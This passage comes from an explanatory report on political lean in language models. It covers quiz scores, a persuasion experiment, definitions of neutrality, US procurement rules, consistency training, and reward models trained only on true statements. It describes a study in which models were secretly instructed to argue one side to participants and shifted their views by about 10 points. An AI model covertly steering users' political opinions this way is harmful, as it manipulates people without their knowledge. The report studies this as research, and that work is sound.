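Every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, which matches the direction of the survey results. But most answers were neutral, including most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, although it had scored on the Democratic side in the survey. The order of the models matched less well. Claude was one of the most conservative models in the survey, yet here its margin of liberal over conservative answers was larger than Grok's or DeepSeek's.

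The labels are uncertain. The judges agreed only modestly, with an average Cohen's κ of 0.38. They also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, so each judge labelled answers from its own company's models.

### The persuasion experiment

A model's lean matters more if it changes what users think. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this with 1,523 Americans, who each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation. The participant then supported or opposed the proposal.

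The researchers used their earlier survey scores to choose models with conservative or liberal positions on each topic. On gun control, for example, the conservative models included Phi 4 and Grok 4.3, and the liberal ones included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some conversations, the model had a hidden instruction to argue for its side. In others, the same model was instructed only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Another group of participants talked to a model instructed to present both sides.

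Across all conversations with conservative or liberal models, participants moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position implied by the model's score. The hidden instructions accounted for this effect. Telling a model to argue its side added 10.6 points. Models without hidden instructions had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers decided in advance to treat as meaningful. The balanced conversations had no detectable effect either.

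The 3.5-point figure therefore averages a large effect with one close to zero, and its size depends on how many conversations included the hidden instruction. It is larger than the effects of roughly 1 to 2 points that Aldahoul and colleagues cite for campaign advertisements. But the advertising studies measured voting intentions, while this one measured opinions on a policy immediately after a conversation, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

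The conversations without instructions also test the scores. The researchers chose models with opposing scores on the same topic, but the models' effects on people did not detectably differ. About half of these conversations ended on the side that the model's score implied, as expected by chance, compared with 60 percent of the steered ones. The models may have presented both sides when nobody told them to argue, or they may have leaned one way without persuading anyone. Some may also have been in the wrong group, because each topic score came from only a few survey questions.

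### Whether a language model can have an ideology

One argument against calling these patterns an ideology is that nothing makes a language model keep its views consistent. People feel uncomfortable when their opinions conflict, belong to groups that share a set of positions, and risk their reputation if they contradict themselves in public. Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge that language models face none of these pressures. Any consistency is a by-product of the training data and of post-training that rewards reasonable-sounding answers. On this view, a left-wing score summarises the answers a model gave but is no reason to expect a left-wing answer in a new situation.

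Coppock and Green's experiments suggest that the argument requires more coherence than most people have. A language model could also learn packages of opinions from what people write, much as Converse thought most people learn them from others. So a model's positions may be related even without the pressures people face, though for different reasons.

Aldahoul and colleagues reply that political scientists have only ever inferred ideology, even that of senators, from stable patterns in the positions people express. Ye and colleagues treat psychological concepts in general similarly, using them to describe systematic patterns in a model's responses without making claims about its inner states.

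A senator's voting record is useful partly because it predicts their other behaviour. Vafa and colleagues found that ranking senators by their speeches gave much the same order as ranking them by their votes. If a model's quiz answers predict only its answers to other quizzes, calling the pattern an ideology overstates the evidence.

Suppose a model reliably gives left-wing answers on quizzes but writes balanced essays. The balanced essays fit the view that nothing connects the model's answers in different settings. But the argument from coherence is no reason to dismiss the quiz results, which form a pattern whatever produced them. On the behavioural account, the model has a left-wing pattern when it answers quizzes and a neutral one when it writes essays, which is accurate but doesn't predict how the model will behave in a third setting.

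A left-wing civil servant who writes neutral briefings would produce the same record. We would still say the civil servant has an ideology, because we expect it to show outside the job, for example in conversation with friends. Researchers can test a model for this by giving it tasks that leave room for a preference, such as open questions that invite a recommendation. If its recommendations lean left across many issues, the quiz score reflects a tendency that doesn't show in its essays. If they have no consistent lean, the score probably describes only how the model answers quizzes.

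The LessWrong critic's repeat of the Washington Post test comes close to this. On contested questions, GPT-5.5's answers showed some preference for the left-leaning side much more often than Claude Opus 4.8's did. By this standard, the evidence of a left-wing tendency beyond quizzes is stronger for GPT-5.5 than for Claude, though both models usually gave the arguments for each side.

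## What a model's lean is measured against

A claim that a model leans left is incomplete without a neutral point to measure from. Researchers, companies and governments use at least five neutral points, often without saying which. The same answer can be neutral by one and biased by another.

### Five neutral points

Political quizzes measure a model's lean from the zero of a scale. Zero is the point where the designers' items and weights balance, so it moves when they change the items. If they added ten statements that only the far right accepts, most people's scores would move to the left even if their views stayed the same.

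A model's lean can also be measured against the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right, or against the midpoint between the main parties. These can be far apart. On the climate scale of Aldahoul and colleagues, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, the median American voter was at 0.14. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.37, which is right of the median voter but left of the midpoint at 0.5.

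The standard in Anthropic's even-handedness test is equal treatment, which a model meets by helping equally well with two mirrored requests, such as essays for and against gun control. The test compares the two responses with each other, so it doesn't require a political centre, and a single response can't pass or fail.

A text can also count as neutral if people on both sides judge it to be, as in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Another standard is that the model takes no position, either by declining to answer or by describing the arguments without choosing between them. OpenAI's test partly uses this standard, since it penalises models for presenting political opinions as their own.

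### The same answer under each definition

Suppose an American asks a chatbot what caused the warming of the past century, and it replies that human activity, mainly burning fossil fuels, caused nearly all of it. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree. Another asks whether states should keep the death penalty, and the chatbot replies that they should abolish it. Evidence alone can't settle this question, because it also depends on what people think murderers deserve.

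| Neutral point | "Human activity caused nearly all of the warming" | "States should abolish the death penalty" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero of a scale | Left, if the quiz codes agreement as left-wing | Libertarian on the Political Compass Test |
| Median US voter | Close to neutral | Slightly left |
| Equal treatment | Depends on whether the model argues as well for natural causes on request | Depends on whether the model argues as well for keeping it on request |
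| Both sides judge it neutral | Probably fails, since many Republicans disagree | Fails |
| No position | Fails | Fails |

The chatbot could easily improve its answer on the death penalty by setting out the arguments about deterrence, retribution, cost and wrongful convictions without recommending a position. If it also wrote equally good essays for both sides on request, it would be neutral or nearly so under all five definitions.

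The same change would make the answer about warming worse. A chatbot that presented human and natural causes as equally plausible would take no position, and more Republicans might find it fair, but it would mislead users about the evidence. A model also fails a test of equal treatment if it writes a persuasive essay about human causes but adds corrections to one about natural causes, even though the corrections are accurate.

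### How the centre moves

Gallup found that 42 percent of Americans supported the death penalty for murder in 1966, 80 percent in 1994 and a little over half in 2024. A model that called for abolition would have been close to the median American in 1966, far to the left in 1994 and slightly to the left in 2024.

Opposing the death penalty would be unremarkable in the European Union, where every member state has abolished it. In Japan, about four in five respondents to government surveys accept the death penalty. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer therefore can't match the median voter in all of these places. If it adapts to each country, it will give users different answers to the same moral question.

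### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give six reasons why no model can achieve it:

1. Every response to a political topic takes some kind of position, and even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
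2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political views too.
3. Doing nothing isn't neutral, because it helps whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
5. Developers train models on text and ratings from people, who have biases of their own.
6. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

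Some of these reasons show only that neutrality is hard to achieve or confirm. A coin can be fair even though each toss lands on one side. The points about moderate views and inaction are stronger, but they mainly undermine defining neutrality as the midpoint or as taking no position. A model can help supporters and opponents of the death penalty equally well without finding a midpoint or being inactive. Equal treatment does depend on the value that both groups deserve the same help. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

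They also think neutrality is worth pursuing, because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds. Citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, they propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
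| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Users may be confused, or read a bare fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its bias | The text may still influence readers |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and both sides' topics alike | Answers can't suit individual users |
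| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's politics | Users hear their own views repeated |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete | Users get contradictory answers, and some models may spread misinformation |

Some of the eight techniques are incompatible. For example, a model can't treat all users alike and also mirror each user's politics. It also isn't clear what the techniques approximate. If the political spectrum has no neutral point, a model can't be close to one. The techniques make more sense as separate standards, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

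Choosing between them requires deciding what kind of question the user has asked. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for this, and mention that it is hard to place the question of whether human activity causes climate change in it. A developer will want a direct answer if they treat that question as factual, and several views if they treat it as a matter of opinion.

The researchers also tested several models, all now old, after deciding which technique models should use for each type of question. GPT-4o presented several reasonable views on 99.3 percent of questions about political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on 20.8 percent. On questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 68.8 percent of the time. The declaration includes housing and medical care, which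 many American conservatives don't consider rights, so expecting models to support them directly is a political choice.

### Whether to keep the word "bias"

Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because neutrality has no agreed definition. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the true value, and without a definition of neutrality, there is no true value to compare a model's politics with. They compare models with American legislators, judges and voters, which shows whom a model resembles without implying that any of these groups is neutral.

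The best case for keeping the term "bias" is that some faults don't depend on a model's political position. Suppose a chatbot explains to Democrats how to register to vote but gives Republicans a vague reply. This is unfair wherever the political centre is, and "lean" is too weak a word for it. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They argue that someone who hates cats isn't necessarily biased against them if that person dislikes all animals equally.

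Statisticians measure bias relative to a quantity they specify, and a political test can likewise specify its standard. "Bias" would then mean unequal treatment under that standard, and "lean" would mean a position relative to a reference group. Some political judgement would remain, because somebody still has to decide which requests mirror each other.

### The US federal rules

The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling it language models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and the official text appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on matters such as race and gender. The order covers only what federal agencies buy, and requires them to choose language models developed according to two principles:

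- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", which stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

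The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. The guidance restates the second principle without mentioning DEI. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user resources and a way to report violations. Agencies can ask for more, such as system prompts and the results of tests with pairs of political prompts. But OMB doesn't specify a neutral point, a required test or a passing score.

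In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves. Agencies also don't have to add the new terms to existing contracts where doing so is impracticable. Hickok's main example is Grok, which the government continued to use after civil society groups warned OMB that it was neither objective nor neutral. The groups cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its scepticism about the Holocaust death toll.

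The rules were still in force in late 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October described compliance as mandatory and provided contract templates. An earlier Pentagon directive had ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, a deadline that a commentator in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called unrealistic. OMB's guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless its director decides otherwise.

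The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, has drafted a contract clause that covers both principles. The March 2026 draft told contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that models followed them, and the June draft told contractors simply to ensure it, as Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that an industry coalition replied that contractors generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality.

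The final version of the GSA clause mostly drops the neutrality wording and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. OMB still requires contract terms on both factual accuracy and neutrality, so agencies may have to add their own.

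### Whether the two principles can conflict

The principles are mostly compatible as the executive order words them. The neutrality principle restricts manipulation and the judgements that developers intentionally build in, so a model that gives accurate answers doesn't violate it merely because one party dislikes them. A left lean that developers didn't intend might not violate it either. The exception for judgements that users can readily discover also seems to allow a partisan model if the vendor publishes the instructions that make it partisan.

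The reference to DEI makes a conflict more likely. The order describes DEI as including the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a model what research has found about discrimination in hiring, a truthful summary may have to discuss these concepts and the evidence for and against them. The order doesn't define where discussing a concept ends and manipulating a response in its favour begins, so it is unclear whether such a summary complies. All of the order's examples of ideological dogma are associated with the left.

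The conflict is plainer in the contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Contractors must ensure that a model's default responses "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This standard applies to the effect of an answer, whatever the developer intended. Saying that human activity caused recent warming disadvantages the view that the causes were natural, and saying that nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity disadvantages a view more common on the left. Read literally, this wording prohibits both answers, even though the clause's truth-seeking requirement calls for them.

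Officials would probably interpret "viewpoint" more narrowly and require neutrality only on questions that evidence doesn't settle. That would remove the contradiction, but somebody would have to decide which questions are settled, and political opponents often disagree about that.

### Training for equal treatment

Phan and colleagues used equal treatment as a training target. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 declined to write a general attack on Islam and instead offered criticism of specific practices and movements, but it wrote a long critique of Christianity as a whole. In their test, models argue for and against each subject in 50 pairs, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism.

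A second model grades the responses in two ways. It measures "sentiment consistency" by comparing the two responses in a pair for differences in rhetoric, such as caveats that appear in only one. It measures "helpfulness consistency" by scoring how directly and fully each response does the task. The researchers use both because a model could score well on the first by hedging every answer, and on the second by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user wants.

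They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 500 prompts for each goal. On the helpfulness prompts, more helpful answers earned a higher reward. On the sentiment prompts, the reward was

reward = (score for balance) × (score for helpfulness).

The reward multiplies the two scores, so a perfectly balanced answer that says nothing useful earns no reward. Adding them would still give it some reward for balance. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers during training, and GPT-5.5 graded the final test. The last column below shows results on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which the researchers hadn't used in training.

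| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model scored higher on all three measures than the other models, including larger ones that the table leaves out. Prompting alone worked less well. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

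Helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of all responses, so despite its name it doesn't measure consistency. A model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50 percent, the same as one that partly helps both. A very high score does limit the possible difference between sides. At 95.1 percent, even if every shortfall were on one side, that side would average about 90 percent. The improvement on Anthropic's test is better evidence of equal treatment because that test compares the two responses.

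The sentiment training also aimed for a midpoint rather than equal treatment. For each topic, Gemini wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning example, and an answer scored highest for balance if it fell midway between them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the examples are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

Training also made the model's policy preferences more centrist, though Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate and recommend policies.

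They argue that their method affects only the contested differences between left-leaning and right-leaning framings and preserves consensus positions. This holds only if both examples are consistent with the consensus. If the right-leaning example about warming expressed doubt that humans caused it, the answer scored as most balanced would express some doubt too.

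## What happened when reward models were trained only on truth

Raters may consider helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness when they choose between two answers, so if a reward model trained on their choices leans left, it's hard to tell which quality is responsible. To isolate truthfulness, Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, then had them score the left-leaning and right-leaning statements in TwinViews-13k. Nearly all of the models favoured the left-leaning statements. The researchers had expected no political lean, since the training statements were about things like planets and film directors. Jad Kabbara, who led the project with Fulay, told MIT News that the team was "actually quite surprised".

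### The four datasets

The researchers took three datasets that others had built to test factual accuracy, and generated a fourth with GPT-4 and Gemini. The table gives a sample pair from each, reworded in places:

| Dataset | Content | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times to a mirror | You will see your reflection | You will summon Bloody Mary |
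| FEVER | Claims about people, films and other subjects, checked against Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt can't take part in sports |
| SciQ | School science questions | On a graph of position against time, the slope shows velocity | On a graph of position against time, the slope shows trajectory |
| Generated statements | 4,000 basic facts and falsehoods | Orangutans are great apes | The first human walked on the moon in the 1950s |

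A reward model learns from pairs of texts, so the researchers matched each correct answer in the first three datasets with an incorrect one to the same question or on the same subject. They paired the generated statements at random, which is why a statement about orangutans is paired with one about the moon landing. TruthfulQA and SciQ already included a question for each text, and the researchers added a request for a true statement to the texts in the other two datasets.

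The researchers sorted several thousand generated statements into 2,000 groups by meaning and kept one true and one false statement from each to avoid near-duplicates. They read several hundred statements and judged 90 to 95 percent to be objectively true or false. One of the false statements they printed gives the Earth's population as about 6 billion, which was correct around 2000.

Some false statements are also easy to spot without knowing the facts. In one SciQ pair, the true statement says that "thermal energy" from a warm cola melts ice, and the false one says "protective energy" instead. A reward model could reject the false statement just because the phrase is unusual. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than a notion of truth.

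### Training and result

The reward models started from Pythia, a family of open base models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Fulay and colleagues used versions with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size five times on each of the four datasets, each time drawing a new random split with 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent held back. The 60 runs took about 20 hours on a graphics card.

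They then averaged the five runs for each combination. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average than the right-leaning ones. The gap was usually wider in larger models.

If the 12 combinations were independent and equally likely to lean either way, at least 11 would lean left only about 0.3 percent of the time. This figure overstates the evidence because the combinations aren't independent. All use base models from the Pythia family, which learned from the same text, and all score the same political statements from TwinViews. Anything in Pythia or the wording of TwinViews that favours the left could affect all 12 results.

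A difference in training method also complicates the trend with size. The researchers adjusted every parameter of the smallest model but trained the two larger ones with LoRA, which takes less compute. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Fulay and colleagues don't report how often the reward models ranked true statements above false ones in the held-out data, so it's unclear how much the models learned about truth, especially from the generated statements. If each generated statement appeared in one pair, there were 2,000 pairs, including 1,600 for training. The models were trained on each pair once, in batches of 128, so their parameters were updated only about 13 times.

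### The search for political content

Political statements in the training data would be a simple explanation for the lean. If a dataset labelled left-leaning claims as true, the reward models could have learned directly from those labels to favour the left.

To check this, the researchers had GPT-4 produce keywords for a list of political topics, searched all four datasets for them, and read every match. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA was political, as was less than 1 percent of each other dataset. The counts by topic add up to 201 examples in TruthfulQA, 111 in FEVER, 35 in SciQ and 13 among the generated statements. The largest topic in TruthfulQA was the domestic economy, with 77 examples, and all 35 in SciQ were about the environment. Few examples favoured a side. One that arguably did was a question about the main cause of recent global warming, with "human actions" as the answer. The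 researchers removed the political examples before training.

They also had GPT-3 classify 1,000 examples from each dataset, and again found little political content. In the prompt, they introduced every text as "a statement about a political issue" and then asked whether it concerned one of the listed topics. If this wording had any effect, it should have inflated the count, so the low result is reassuring.

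These checks make it unlikely that the reward models learned their political lean from openly political examples. But political and non-political facts are hard to separate. One of the printed SciQ pairs is about what the ozone layer protects the Earth from. The question isn't partisan, but its answer often appears in texts about environmental regulation. Removing political examples also doesn't remove what Pythia had already learned about politics from its original training text.

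TruthfulQA also has little variety. It contains only 817 questions, so if 201 examples are about 2 percent of the data, most questions must appear in many pairs, with different combinations of right and wrong answers.

### The word-pattern baseline

The lean could also come from style. If the false statements in the training data and the right-leaning statements in TwinViews both contained many negations, a reward model might learn to score negations low and so score the right-leaning statements lower, without learning anything about politics.

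Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler program, a naive Bayes classifier, which they trained separately on each dataset. It counts words and phrases of up to three words and ignores everything else about a text. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its score for a text is

score = Σ log(P(phrase | true)/P(phrase | false)),

where the sum covers every such word and phrase in the text. Suppose "only" accounts for 1 percent of the phrases in false statements and 0.2 percent in true ones. Each "only" then adds log(0.2/1) = −1.6 to the score. If right-leaning statements use such words more often, the classifier will favour the left, and the same cue could explain the reward models' lean.

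For the generated statements, the classifier's lean resembled that of the reward models, and Fulay and colleagues conclude that style may be the most likely explanation there. For the other three datasets, the classifier's results had no clear relationship to the direction or size of the reward models' lean. Without the generated statements, nine combinations remain, and at least eight of them lean left.

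The printed samples also suggest that negation alone can't be the common cause of the left lean. Seven of the ten false FEVER statements contain "only", "not", "refused" or "incapable", and none of the ten true ones do. In TruthfulQA, the true answer is more likely to contain a negation because it often corrects a misconception, as in "There is no such fact". A reward model that relied on negation would therefore learn to penalize it from FEVER and reward it from TruthfulQA, yet training on either dataset mostly produced a left lean.

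The baseline rules out simple word counts as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule out every effect of style. The classifier learns nothing about words that don't appear in its training data. A language model has learned that "incapable" and "undermine" are both negative words, so a reward model trained on FEVER could learn to mark down a negative tone, including in words that don't appear in FEVER. It might then mark down the right-leaning statement on public transport in TwinViews, for example, which says that investment "should be minimized".

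### Which topics leaned left

Fulay and colleagues used a linear regression to compare topics, once for the 12 truth-trained combinations and once for the three preference-trained reward models. For a statement scored by a given model, it has the form

reward = model effect + topic effect + (*m* + *t*) × *R*.

The paper's table marks positive coefficients as conservative, so *R* must be 1 for right-leaning statements and 0 for left-leaning ones. The main effect of political lean, *m*, is −0.050 for the truth-trained models and −0.516 for the preference-trained ones. Each topic also has its own coefficient, *t*.

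For a left-leaning statement the last term is zero, so the average gap between right-leaning and left-leaning statements on a topic is *m* + *t*, the main effect plus the topic's coefficient. The main effect alone is the gap for a reference topic, which the table doesn't name. A positive *t* therefore means only that the gap is further right than on the reference topic, and readers have to add *m* to see which side scored higher. On immigration, for example, the preference-trained models have a coefficient of +0.167 and a main effect of −0.516, so the gap is −0.349 and they still favoured the left.

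Here are the coefficients and the resulting gaps for all 15 topics. A negative gap means that the left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Truth-trained: *t* | Truth-trained: gap | Preference-trained: *t* | Preference-trained: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.182 | −0.232 | −0.153 | −0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 | −0.022 | −0.538 |
| Renewable energy | −0.061 | −0.111 | −0.344 | −0.860 |
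| Immigration | −0.051 | −0.101 | +0.167 | −0.349 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.072 | +0.133 | −0.383 |
| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 | −0.855 | −1.371 |
| Gun control | +0.005 | −0.045 | −0.199 | −0.715 |
| Infrastructure | +0.013 | −0.037 | −0.566 | −1.082 |
| Minimum wage | +0.036 | −0.014 | −0.083 | −0.599 |
| Animal rights | +0.037 | −0.013 | −0.843 | −1.359 |
| Higher education | +0.063 | +0.013 | −0.357 | −0.873 |
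| Health care | +0.067 | +0.017 | −0.028 | −0.544 |
| Education | +0.073 | +0.023 | +0.105 | −0.411 |
| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 | +0.641 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 | +0.033 | −0.483 |

The truth-trained models favoured the left on ten topics and the right on five. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that they clearly favoured the right on the death penalty and taxation, but that the gaps on health care and the two education topics could be zero. The preference-trained models favoured the right only on taxation, and that gap is about the size of its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably larger for both sets of models, because many TwinViews statements are nearly identical.

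Fulay and colleagues name climate, energy and labour unions as topics with an especially strong left lean. Climate has the widest gap in the preference-trained models, but it ranks only sixth in the truth-trained models, where its gap is barely wider than the reference topic's. The truth-trained models' strongest lean is on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values and contested economics.

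The truth-trained gaps are small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.05 gives the left-leaning statement a 51 percent chance of being preferred, and the gap for labour unions gives it a 56 percent chance. The preference-trained gaps are wider on every topic, and the main effect is about ten times as large, but the two groups' scores are in different units, so this doesn't mean the preference-trained models are ten times as left-leaning. The three preference-trained models also differ in scale from each other, so a model with widely spread scores can dominate their column.

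### The missing controls

Every run trained a reward model to prefer true statements, so the experiment has no comparison group. Fulay and colleagues report no runs with shuffled labels, where chance decides which statement in a pair counts as true, or with reversed labels, where the reward model learns to prefer falsehoods.

A reversed run would help to separate two possible sources of the gap. Let *T* be the part that comes from learning to prefer truth, and *B* the part that comes from everything else, such as the base model, the wording of TwinViews and the side effects of any extra training. If the two parts simply add, then

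gap with correct labels = *B* + *T*

gap with reversed labels = *B* − *T*,

so *T* is half the difference between the gaps and *B* is half their sum. Suppose correct labels give a gap of −0.05. If reversed labels gave +0.05, *T* would be −0.05 and *B* would be zero, and learning to prefer truth would account for the whole lean. If reversed labels gave −0.03, *T* would be only −0.01 and *B* would be −0.04. Shuffled labels would estimate *B* directly.

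These controls matter most for the generated statements. The part of a reward model that outputs the score usually starts from random values, so it can score one side's statements higher by chance before any training. Thirteen small adjustments may not change that bias much. Repeating all 60 runs with reversed labels would take roughly another 20 hours of computing.

Later experiments with other kinds of training show that *B* can be large. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one version of a language model to prefer sports teams from coastal areas and another to prefer Southern teams. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved far from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other, with no clear lean either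 way. Kamal and colleagues also found that non-political training text can shift political scores.

The content of the training data can also set the direction. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics shifted it the same way on unrelated subjects, including criminal justice and the environment. Here *T* was large. The answers were factually defensible, but the researchers chose them for their slant, whereas Fulay and colleagues tried to remove politics from their data. Neither result shows how much of the gap in the truth-training experiment comes from *B* and how much from *T*.

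The base model could also matter. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data and found that the Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement, while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships. These values aren't left or right, but the result suggests that a lean found only in Pythia might not appear in other model families.

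### Newer models and real use

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the truth-training experiment on Pythia or newer models. The result therefore rests on one team's work with base models from 2023, all very small by current standards.

The nearest later test, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), used a different method called steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. The researchers tried to make Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B hallucinate less, meaning make fewer unsupported or contradictory claims. In one version, they averaged the internal numbers separately over examples with and without hallucination, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and removed that direction from the model's computations. They then asked the models whether they agreed with the left-leaning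 or the right-leaning statement in TwinViews pairs, and compared the share of left-leaning choices before and after steering.

The shifts ranged from 25 percentage points to the right to 28 points to the left, depending on the model and the steering method. If any reduction in false claims moved models left, most of the shifts should have been to the left. However, the steering often reduced hallucination only modestly. Some of the hallucination tests also required a model to answer from a supplied text that contradicted known facts, which rewards faithfulness to the text rather than truth. The study is therefore weak evidence against a general link between truthfulness and a left lean, and it didn't involve reward models.

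Relying on TwinViews limits both studies. GPT-3.5 wrote the dataset's statements, and the topics and the meaning of left and right are largely American. If the left-leaning statements more often sound like factual claims, a reward model trained to recognise facts might favour them for that reason. Testing with statements written by partisans of each side, or with disputes from another country, would show whether the lean depends on this dataset.

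Fulay and colleagues also measured only scores and didn't use the truth-trained reward models to train a chatbot, so the effect on what users would read is unknown. Even a small gap could matter if developers gave the reward a strong influence. With the β of 0.1 used in the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.05 would turn two equally likely answers into a 62 to 38 percent split in favour of the left-leaning one. With a β of 1, the split would be 51 to 49.

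## Why training on truth might move a model to the left

Fulay and colleagues leave open why their truth-trained reward models favoured left-leaning statements. The lean could come from the Pythia base models, from similarities between true statements and left-leaning ones, from training on one subject affecting judgments on another, or from the way language models represent truth and politics internally. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations on the truth-trained models themselves, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other models.

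### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model keeps nearly everything in the base model it starts from, so associations from the base model's training text can carry over into its scores. If this explains the lean, the lean should appear with every truth dataset, differ between families of base models, and weaken as the reward model is trained on more data.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* provides the best evidence that reward models inherit values. The study had ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It then compared the rankings of words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends".

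Achievement words ranked higher in the Llama-based models than in the Gemma-based ones, while relationship words ranked higher in the Gemma-based models. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five relationship words and no achievement words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words in the Llama-based models.

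The same difference already existed in the language models underneath. To show this, the researchers calculated an implicit reward for each word, which in its simplest form is

implicit reward = log(P(word in Llama)/P(word in Gemma)).

The implicit reward is the reward that standard post-training would need to turn Gemma's answers into Llama's. A word with a probability of 0.5 in Llama and 0.1 in Gemma has an implicit reward of log 5, or about 1.6. After the researchers weighted the words so that very rare ones didn't dominate, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

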